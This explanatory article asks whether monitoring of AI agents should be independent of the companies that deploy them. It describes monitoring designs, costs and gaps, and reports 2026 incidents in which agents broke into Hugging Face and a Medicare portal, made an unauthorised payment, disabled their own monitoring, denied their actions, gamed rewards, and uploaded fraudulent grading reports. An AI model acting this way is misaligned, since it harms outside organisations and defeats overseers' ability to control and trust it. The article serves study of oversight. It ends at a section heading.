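# Should monitoring of AI agents be independent of the companies that deploy them?

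## Monitoring an AI agent and what independence could mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. Most agents are built around a large language model, the same sort of model used in chatbots, but other software carries out what the model writes. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request and agents as "autopilots" that act for a user with little supervision. OpenAI released an early commercial agent, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser.

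Monitoring an agent means recording what it does and examining the record, either while the agent works or later. The company that trains the model (the developer) and the company that runs an agent built on it (the deployer) do most of this themselves, and they are often the same company. As agents have come to handle money, private correspondence and access to other people's computers, people now debate whether a separate body, private or public, should do part of the monitoring. The question has no single answer, because monitoring consists of several jobs and several firms hold the records.

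### The records of one booking

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight and two hotel nights for a conference, and gives it access to an email account and a payment card. The deployer's software combines the request with standing instructions and sends both to the model. The model writes some reasoning, followed by a tool call to search the inbox. The software runs the search and returns the conference dates, and the model then writes a call to open an airline's website. After a few dozen such exchanges, the agent enters the card number and a confirmation arrives. The transcript is the ordered record of the whole run, including its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

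If one company both developed and deployed the agent, it can hold nearly all of the transcript. Otherwise the pieces lie in different places.

| Holder | Records of the booking | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every input to the model and every output, with time, session and customer account | What the tools did next, and anything the deployer's software changed before the call |
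| Deployer | The traveller's request, standing instructions, tool calls, results and errors | The model's inner workings, and what the airline did with the booking |
| Cloud host | Machines rented, computing power used, network connections | In most cases, the purpose of the activity |
| Airline, hotel, email provider, bank | Log-ins, searches, messages and payments on their own systems | The model, session and deployer behind them |
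| Traveller | Permissions granted, account settings, the confirmation | Most of the steps in between |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this split an observability gap. If the agent had flooded the hotel's website with requests, the hotel would have a record of the traffic but would not know which model provider to contact. The provider would have a record of the session but no efficient way to pick it out from the others running at the time. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in 2026, the two companies at first investigated separately.

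The proposed remedy is a "canary", a distinctive string such as an invented reference code. Someone with authority to investigate plants the string in a page the agent will read, and the provider searches its logs for it within a narrow window of time. Detection was nearly perfect in tests where the agent's operator did not try to evade it. However, the method depends on the provider being honest, and it does not work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

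The hotel's log is even less useful if the agent signs in as the traveller. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent acts under a person's credentials, its actions look exactly like that person's own in every later log.

Records also expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies, unless the law required otherwise. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Agentverse, a platform for running agents, offered only a rolling log with no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). A traveller who disputes a charge after six weeks could find that no one has kept a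 record of the agent's reasoning, even though the bank still has a record of the payment.

### Stopping an action and reconstructing it later

A monitor that works during the run can prevent harm, for example by holding the hotel payment when the price exceeds a limit and asking the traveller to confirm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a second language model for this, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Someone who reads the transcript a month later is too late to prevent harm in that run, but can work out what went wrong and compare the transcript with a thousand others.

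An outsider could review an agent's records afterwards far more easily than it could block the agent's actions. A blocking monitor has to decide before an action, such as a payment, goes through, so its operator needs a live connection to the deployer's systems and the power to interrupt them. Reviewing records requires only an accurate copy of them. Public bodies that run agents need live monitoring as much as companies do. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing, which included live monitoring.

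Both kinds of monitoring depend on how much the evidence reveals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as the degree to which observers can tell from its actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Independence cannot make up for low monitorability. If a model's written reasoning stops reflecting what drives its behaviour, a public body that receives the full transcript can't explain that behaviour any better than the company can. An outsider who receives only half the transcript has less evidence than the company's staff. Taylor and colleagues tested new models and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

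### The six jobs of monitoring

Monitoring an AI agent involves six jobs: recording what it does, holding the record (custody), deciding who may see it (access), examining it (analysis), releasing the findings (publication) and paying for the work. Custody means physical and legal control of the record, including the power to delete it or refuse to hand it over. In company-run monitoring, the developer or deployer makes, keeps and reads the records. In third-party monitoring, a separate private or non-profit body does at least one of the six jobs. Monitoring is public when a state body does at least one of them, or when anyone may inspect the record.

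A monitoring system can be independent in one job and dependent in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a regulator appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access but uses the audited company's own AI model to analyze reports that the company's agent wrote about itself. Payment and access are independent, but recording is not, and the analysis is independent in name only. In the second, payment is the dependent part, because the company hires and pays an outside firm. The firm uses another vendor's model together with fixed rules, and it works from signed records in a log whose outside witnesses would expose any later change.

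Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a company that wants an undeserved clean report needs to compromise the audit on only one scale. The regulator's auditor gets 0 and the hired firm gets 2. For this rule, they assume that a 2 on one scale is worth about as much as a 2 on another, and they admit that they require this of the scales but cannot prove it. The scales also don't cover publication, so an audit could get a 3 and never be published.

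The scale for shared components matters because AI now does most of the analysis of agents. If *n* reviewers tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, they are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of reviewers is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measured panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to roughly two independent judges, though the panel was scoring text, not auditing agents. In their worked example, an internal audit team with a second agent from the same model family caught 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That figure depends on assumed values and does not describe a real company, but the example shows why a separate team is not enough to make an analysis independent.

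### The proposal of 2024

Much of the debate goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper argues that testing before release cannot supply this information, because users later connect agents to new tools and give them new instructions. An agent can also take several consequential steps before anyone notices, or start other agents to do part of the work. Some harms appear only in aggregate. For example, bias in an agent that screens job applicants may show up only after years of hiring across many employers.

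One of the three measures they proposed is an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that shows that an agent was involved, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark in an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. Designers have to choose which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent. An "agent card" could go with it and describe the underlying system (test results, past incidents), the particular agent (its goals, tools and permissions) and the people and firms behind it. The hotel would know from the identifier that software was making the booking, and could refuse it or ask for security guarantees. A regulator that received many complaints about a scam could match the identifier to its card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

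Real-time monitoring, the second measure, would flag problems as they occur. It suits clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. The deployer could pause a doubtful action until the user approves it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Some problems, such as collusion over prices, involve several agents, so a monitor would have to combine information about all of them. Chan and colleagues stress that real-time monitoring doesn't require stored records. A messaging app, for example, can delete a harmful message in transit without archiving everyone's chats.

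The third, activity logs, would record inputs and outputs for later study, in summary or in full detail. The logs may have to be kept long after an agent stops running, because some harms surface later.

Deployers were the obvious party to do all this, since agents' inputs and outputs already pass through their systems. For agents that people run without a deployer, Chan and colleagues suggested two other kinds of intermediary. Cloud companies could detect very large deployments and ask customers to prove they had visibility measures in place. Banks, websites and other services could refuse agents without identifiers, although an agent can get around this by using a website the way a human would. Independent bodies might have to certify the identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites. Of the six jobs, the proposal left recording, custody and most analysis to the firms that supply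 and serve agents, and let outsiders take part through identifiers and requests for access.

Much of the paper consists of warnings. If agents do most of what people used to do for themselves, records of agents' activity would show what people do, and would be easier to collect because the activity runs through a few companies. Governments or deployers could use these records for surveillance. A handful of cloud providers dominate their market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If important services admitted only agents from approved deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, including excessive logging. Chan and colleagues say regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, could lead to this.

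They suggested collecting less data where the risk is low, releasing totals instead of individual records, and having a third party approve any request for identifiable data. Trusts that decide on users' behalf could hold some of the records. They asked for voluntary standards and further study before the measures became compulsory. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter account for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Chan adds that information alone does not reduce risk, and that somebody must be ready to act on it quickly.

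### What has followed

Parts of the proposal now exist. Chan and colleagues later outlined a wider infrastructure for agents, including incident reporting and ways to reverse an agent's actions. Other researchers extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons, so that an agent can carry its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes both efforts. Companies can buy tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse that trace each step an agent takes. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

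Nearly all of this helps companies monitor their own agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build the logging, deployers to configure it and protect the logs from tampering, and whoever coordinates a group of agents to keep the audit trails coherent. It says "authorised parties" should be able to reconstruct what happened, but it assigns all three tasks within the supply chain. Progress on sharing records between organisations has been slower. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that formats for exchanging audit logs are emerging, but none had been widely adopted as of April 2026.

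### The case for each side

The case for leaving monitoring with the companies starts with their knowledge of the context. Ezell and colleagues want outside investigators to have more access, but they grant that developers have complete documentation of their systems and know which tools they gave them. An outsider reading the transcript of the hotel booking may not know that an odd request was a routine test.

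Speed also matters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers that run from probes of a model's internal activity, through a reviewing model and an investigative agent, to human staff who can step in before an incident grows. An outside body would need a place in that chain to do the same work. Copying records also creates a security risk, because a transcript can contain private emails, card details and passwords, and every additional holder is another target for thieves.

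Independent monitoring could also expose trade secrets, because reasoning traces and system documents show how a product works. Redwood Research offers a partial answer in a proposal on a narrower matter, how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down. Redwood thinks outsiders could verify company reports on this by interviewing employees and giving them a whistleblowing channel, without seeing the model's architecture. The outsiders would then rely on what employees know and are willing to tell them.

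The argument for independence begins with conflict of interest. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that in an ordinary audit log, the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays the record. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. The conflict may extend to the monitoring software. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report that monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents used inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models.

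Even if every company were honest, their incident figures also couldn't be compared if each company counted its own incidents by its own definitions. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack the logs an investigator would need to establish a cause. Outsiders can fill some of the gap with public information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for example, documented 30 widely used agents under the same headings.

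Public trust is harder to measure. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026. When people outside a company reveal what one of its agents did, the public has less reason to believe that the company's account of its other agents is complete, even if its monitoring is good.

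## What AI companies' own monitoring catches and discloses

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agent monitoring in the second half of 2026, after their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The accounts cover how the monitoring works, what it missed and what changed afterwards. The companies were writing about themselves, so the failures they admit are stronger evidence than the successes.

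### From transcript to stopped run

OpenAI screens the transcript in layers. The first layer includes probes, which are small classifiers. After its investigative agent has looked at a case, OpenAI runs a further automated investigation before the case goes to human staff.

The hard part of monitoring is judging whether an action fits the agent's instructions. An agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up as the user asked or destroying the user's work, and the command looks the same either way. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for customers who build agents on its models, says OpenAI's monitoring system checks how an agent interprets its instructions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

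The system then ranks its alerts. In a version that OpenAI described in March 2026, the highest severity level covered rare cases such as "coherent scheming", in which a model deceives people deliberately and persistently. That version reviewed each run within 30 minutes after it ended, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, so it could alert staff but not prevent anything during the run.

Serious alerts at OpenAI now page researchers and security engineers. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. The company eventually wants severe alerts to shut an agent down without waiting for a person.

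Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic put a modified version into its riskier reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks and a scoring program rewards success. The modification is meant to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the monitor, since penalising a model whenever it gets caught can teach it to hide the behaviour.

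### Which agents the monitoring covers

Both companies changed their coverage in the summer of 2026.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used by staff | Most internal coding agents before July; since August, all work with tools by its most capable models | Transcripts of coding agents reviewed afterwards; since August, most other internal agents too |
| Training | Many of the largest runs before July; since August, all runs with tools by models above a set capability | Automated review of training environments; since August, a real-time classifier in riskier ones |
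| Evaluations | Not the July cybersecurity tests; since August, the same rule as for training | Mostly samples of transcripts, read afterwards; since August, real-time blocking in its own cybersecurity tests |
| Customers' agents | Depends on how the customer connects to the model | Real-time classifiers on generally released models, aimed at prohibited cyber activity |

Monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic was weakest during evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the tests during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says that its earlier security work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Cybersecurity evaluators often use models with reduced safeguards, because safeguards would hide what the models can do, so some of the least restrained agents were also among the least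 monitored.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of such models to run their own real-time monitors, which should end the exercise when an agent leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic sets the rule, but the evaluators do the recording and the first analysis.

### What the monitors found

By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, across tens of millions of runs. IT Brief Australia reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others they had not reported.

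That last result is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. If an agent hid something from both the staff and the monitor, the comparison would still show a perfect result. OpenAI, which evaluates its own monitoring, has since added tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current traffic.

Anthropic reports that in February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company then resumed training from a point before the model had learned the habit.

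OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it had used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. The claim is good evidence that the transcripts contained warning signs, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident.

Most of what is known about the incidents that company monitoring missed comes from OpenAI's public misalignment reports. The company set up a disclosure page after the Hugging Face incident and published six reports under a new framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI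 discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In one of the June incidents, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made a payment from it without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. In another June incident, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. A second model, which was grading the research task, did not consistently flag the behaviour. The models in both incidents had written down their doubts, but nobody had read them in time.

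More recent incidents have come out faster. OpenAI published one from 6 October within ten days, after extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The improvement may be real, but recent incidents would seem to come out faster even without one, because an October incident that takes three months to discover cannot appear on the list until January.

### The Medicare breach

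In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

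Documents the government tabled in parliament give the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the breach in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

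For up to 55 of the 84 days between 18 June and 10 September, OpenAI had not recorded the incident, which was a failure of detection. It then went at least 29 days without telling the agency about the incident it had recorded. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

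The government was also slow. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, called it "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. Coker also quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who was struck by how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the breach.

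Services Australia, a public body independent of OpenAI, ran the portal but did not notice the intrusion before OpenAI's email. To detect it sooner, an outside monitor would have had to read the agent's transcript or recognise unusual traffic at the portal. Shortening the 29-day delay would have been much easier, because OpenAI had already found the intrusion.

### Agents that weakened the monitoring

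In October 2026, two OpenAI agents disrupted the monitoring of their own behaviour during routine internal coding tasks. In the task dated 3 October, the agent had applied an ordinary instruction too broadly. One agent denied what it had done, and the cause remains unknown, according to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI described both in a report updated on 20 October and revised one of its review checks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). The article also includes a cybersecurity researcher's warning that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it.

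Moving the records to an independent body would not by itself keep them complete, because an agent that can interfere with the recording software can still leave gaps. That software has to be out of the agent's reach, which a company can arrange without an outsider. An outsider who expected a continuous stream of data would at least notice if it stopped, and would not have to rely on the agent to explain why.

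Models used as reviewers can also misbehave. In the 6 October incident, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. A company that uses its own models as both agents and reviewers needs another check on the reviewers, such as a different model, fixed rules or a person.

### What monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, explain why few companies that deploy AI agents can store every transcript, screen all of them with their best model and have a person look at everything suspicious. Their example is a bank whose agents open accounts for new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the data would become impractical.

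Screening adds computing costs. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's outputs, first raised the cost of running the model by about 23%. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

Running a light check first reduces overhead because the full check then runs on only part of the traffic. If the light check adds an overhead of *a*, the full check adds *b*, and the light check passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, the total overhead is *a* + *f* × *b*. With 23% for *b* and invented values of 0.5% for *a* and 2% for *f*, the total is 0.96%. However, the pair catches a bad case only if both checks catch it, so if each catches 90% of the bad cases that reach it, the pair catches 81%. The 1% figure may also be too low for agents, because deciding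 whether an agent has followed its instructions can require reading hundreds of steps.

The scarcest resource in monitoring is people to review alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen note that analysts in corporate security centres face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% report burnout. Tired reviewers miss real signals, a problem known as alert fatigue. Even a very accurate monitor can cause it. One that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would produce 20,000 false alerts over 20 million such runs.

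Anthropic had a similar problem screening training environments. By spring 2026, its staff were creating environments faster than they could vet them, and a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. In April, the company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

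Deployers could cut costs by logging only a sample of agents' runs, as network engineers have long done with internet traffic, logging perhaps one packet in every thousand. Sampling works well for common faults. If an agent makes the same mistake in 1,000 runs, a sample of one run in a thousand has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If only one run goes wrong, such as the one that reached the Medicare portal, the chance of including it is 0.1%.

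Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend monitoring agents in proportion to their risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They complain that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. Their approach is sensible, but a company can easily misjudge an agent's risk. The Medicare agent was dangerous because it had internet access and lacked safeguards, even though its task, researching public medical spending, sounds low-risk. An agent's permissions are thus a better guide to its risk than its assignment.

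Instead of monitoring agents, some critics would restrict them by running them in isolated environments and limiting their tools. Restrictions are often cheaper, and OpenAI responded to its incidents partly by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted. The agents that reached Hugging Face had started inside an isolated environment.

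### Banks and other ordinary deployers

Most companies that use agents did not train the model and cannot see inside it. The bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's example depends on several vendors that do not share records with one another. The bank's need for monitoring is growing because agents increasingly act instead of only retrieving information. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% to 65%.

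OpenAI offers to monitor agents for customers such as the bank, but its monitoring has large gaps. It does not cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers. It fully covers another, the Responses API, only if the bank's software preserves the context of a conversation in certain ways. Otherwise the system can send an alert but does not stop the agent automatically. The system also works asynchronously, so a transfer may already have gone through when the block arrives, and the block does not reverse it.

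The alerts reveal little. The bank receives an identifier, uses it to retrieve the details, and then must match these with its own records to find out which client was involved. The stated reason is at most a category and may be blank, for example when the bank has an agreement under which OpenAI stores no data. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history and tells customers to keep their own records. A bank with poor logs therefore cannot reconstruct an incident even when OpenAI has detected it.

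A shared format for traces would make the matching easier. One place to build it is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common ways to record what software does. Srikumar and Nguyen want the format to record which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start. The bank could then join records from its model provider, its identity checker and its own systems into one timeline, and a regulator could run the same query on ten banks.

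A record format only sets how vendors write records down. A vendor can follow it and still leave out steps, delete records within a year, refuse to give them to a rival's customer, or enter false information. Preventing this requires contracts or laws on custody and access. Making it easier to combine records from different companies also makes surveillance easier, because the timeline used to explain a disputed loan can also be used to track one client across several companies.

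### Intervention and disclosure

The companies' argument that they have the context and speed to monitor their own agents is strongest for intervention. Anthropic's classifier can stop a tool call before it runs, and OpenAI's half-hour deadline depends on responders who can judge an alert quickly and have permission to pause the activity.

The record of 2026 supports a narrower claim, that the companies could intervene quickly when their monitors were running and someone acted on the results. At OpenAI, an internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July were unaware of its significance, so the team's context did not help them. Hugging Face, which had none of OpenAI's transcripts, publicly disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Outsiders can detect some incidents from their side,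 even if they can't stop the agent.

None of this gives a company a special claim to decide when to disclose. Telling Services Australia about the breach required only a decision to send what was already known, not a live connection to OpenAI's systems or a split-second judgement. Early findings may be wrong, and publishing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. These are reasons to delay a public report, but much weaker reasons to delay a private warning to the organisation whose server has the vulnerability.

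OpenAI also decides which incidents go on its page and which of them count as critical. Nineteen incidents could therefore mean that its agents misbehave more than those of other companies, or that it searches harder and publishes more. An outside body could tell the difference if it had access to the alerts and the rules for closing them, even without the power to stop runs.

Disclosure by one company can also help others detect incidents. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluation records, and Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. Anthropic had the transcripts and the staff to read them, but did not begin that search until OpenAI had published.

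## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had created and held those records and chose which ones to share, so the investigation tested how much outsiders can learn when the company controls the evidence. It is also unusually informative about what they can miss, because the researchers measured the gaps in their evidence and published the results.

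### What the agents did

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairing an internal server that agents had broken into. One evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the intended flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

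OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave one another messages on the server that supplied software packages. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they used login credentials they found on the public internet, ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off.

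Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found the connection to its agents after investigating an alert about unusual activity in its systems.

### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI planned one two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days on its premises.

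OpenAI set the period to be investigated, from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to the package server, to 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. METR had earlier proposed questions much like the first six for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it had handled the incident.

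The team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask OpenAI's staff to collect data for it. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report before publication, except a general description of the scope and terms.

METR had recently listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI allowed the interviews immediately and had provided nearly complete transcripts by the end. It did not provide the training data or the research model, which it had also blocked its own researchers from using. The team could therefore describe what the agents had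 done, but could not rerun the model to see what it would do under different conditions.

### How more transcripts changed the findings

The team started with about 80 transcripts. It asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 others and a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the July visit. In the first draft of the report, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions.

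On 3 August, the team sent OpenAI a list of the broader data it wanted. It offered to proceed without that data as long as the report described what was missing, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take much longer. The team therefore relied on about 285 transcripts during its early-August visit. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains.

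This selection was a reasonable way to find attackers but a poor way to count them. The team could test it because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An agent had written each message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts would show every message being posted. The team drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files. Fifteen of them concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the writers of only three.

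Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched for the same 15 messages more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then ran a larger test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for matches the search had missed, it put the share at roughly 30%, which means the transcripts it had selected left out about 70% of the activity under investigation.

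Wijk and colleagues do not accuse OpenAI of hiding the rest, and OpenAI's larger test confirmed the problem they had found. But OpenAI's staff had not noticed the gap when they assembled the set. Outsiders found it because they had a second record to check the set against.

For the mid-August visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search that retrieved every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July mentioning the message board. It found 1,196, bringing the team's total to about 1,300.

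With the larger set, the researchers corrected some basic mistakes. The label "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was part of the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The team had taken it for a stage in a project. After the early-August visit, the researchers had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Now they could see which agent had written each message, which had read it and what the reader did next. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, and they could not rule out larger changes they had missed.

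OpenAI and the outside team both published their reports on 26 August, and they differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, days before the attack. But the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

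OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the disagreement is about emphasis. It still affects what a company should do next, because hiding answers more carefully would not stop agents that already have them. The evidence on the agents' motives is fairly weak, though. An AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The team did not have time to check those judgements closely.

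### How complete the final set was

The team repeated its test on the final set with another 100 random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a particular agent, but could not find the source of the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board.

The sample narrowly supports that conclusion. If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would still include at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time.

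Some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset and wiped out recent activity, and some transcripts stopped early. The team therefore estimated that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

The test also could not detect agents that had attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board, because the sample came from the board. Agents exchanged some files elsewhere, including through Hugging Face itself, although the team's scans suggest that this was a small part of the total.

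The team had to work out the order of events because the transcripts did not give times for individual actions. It estimated them from points where an agent saw the current time, such as in a website's reply. When the team tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, a further check that an outsider with the files but without the company's help would not have had.

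### Using OpenAI's model to read its agents' records

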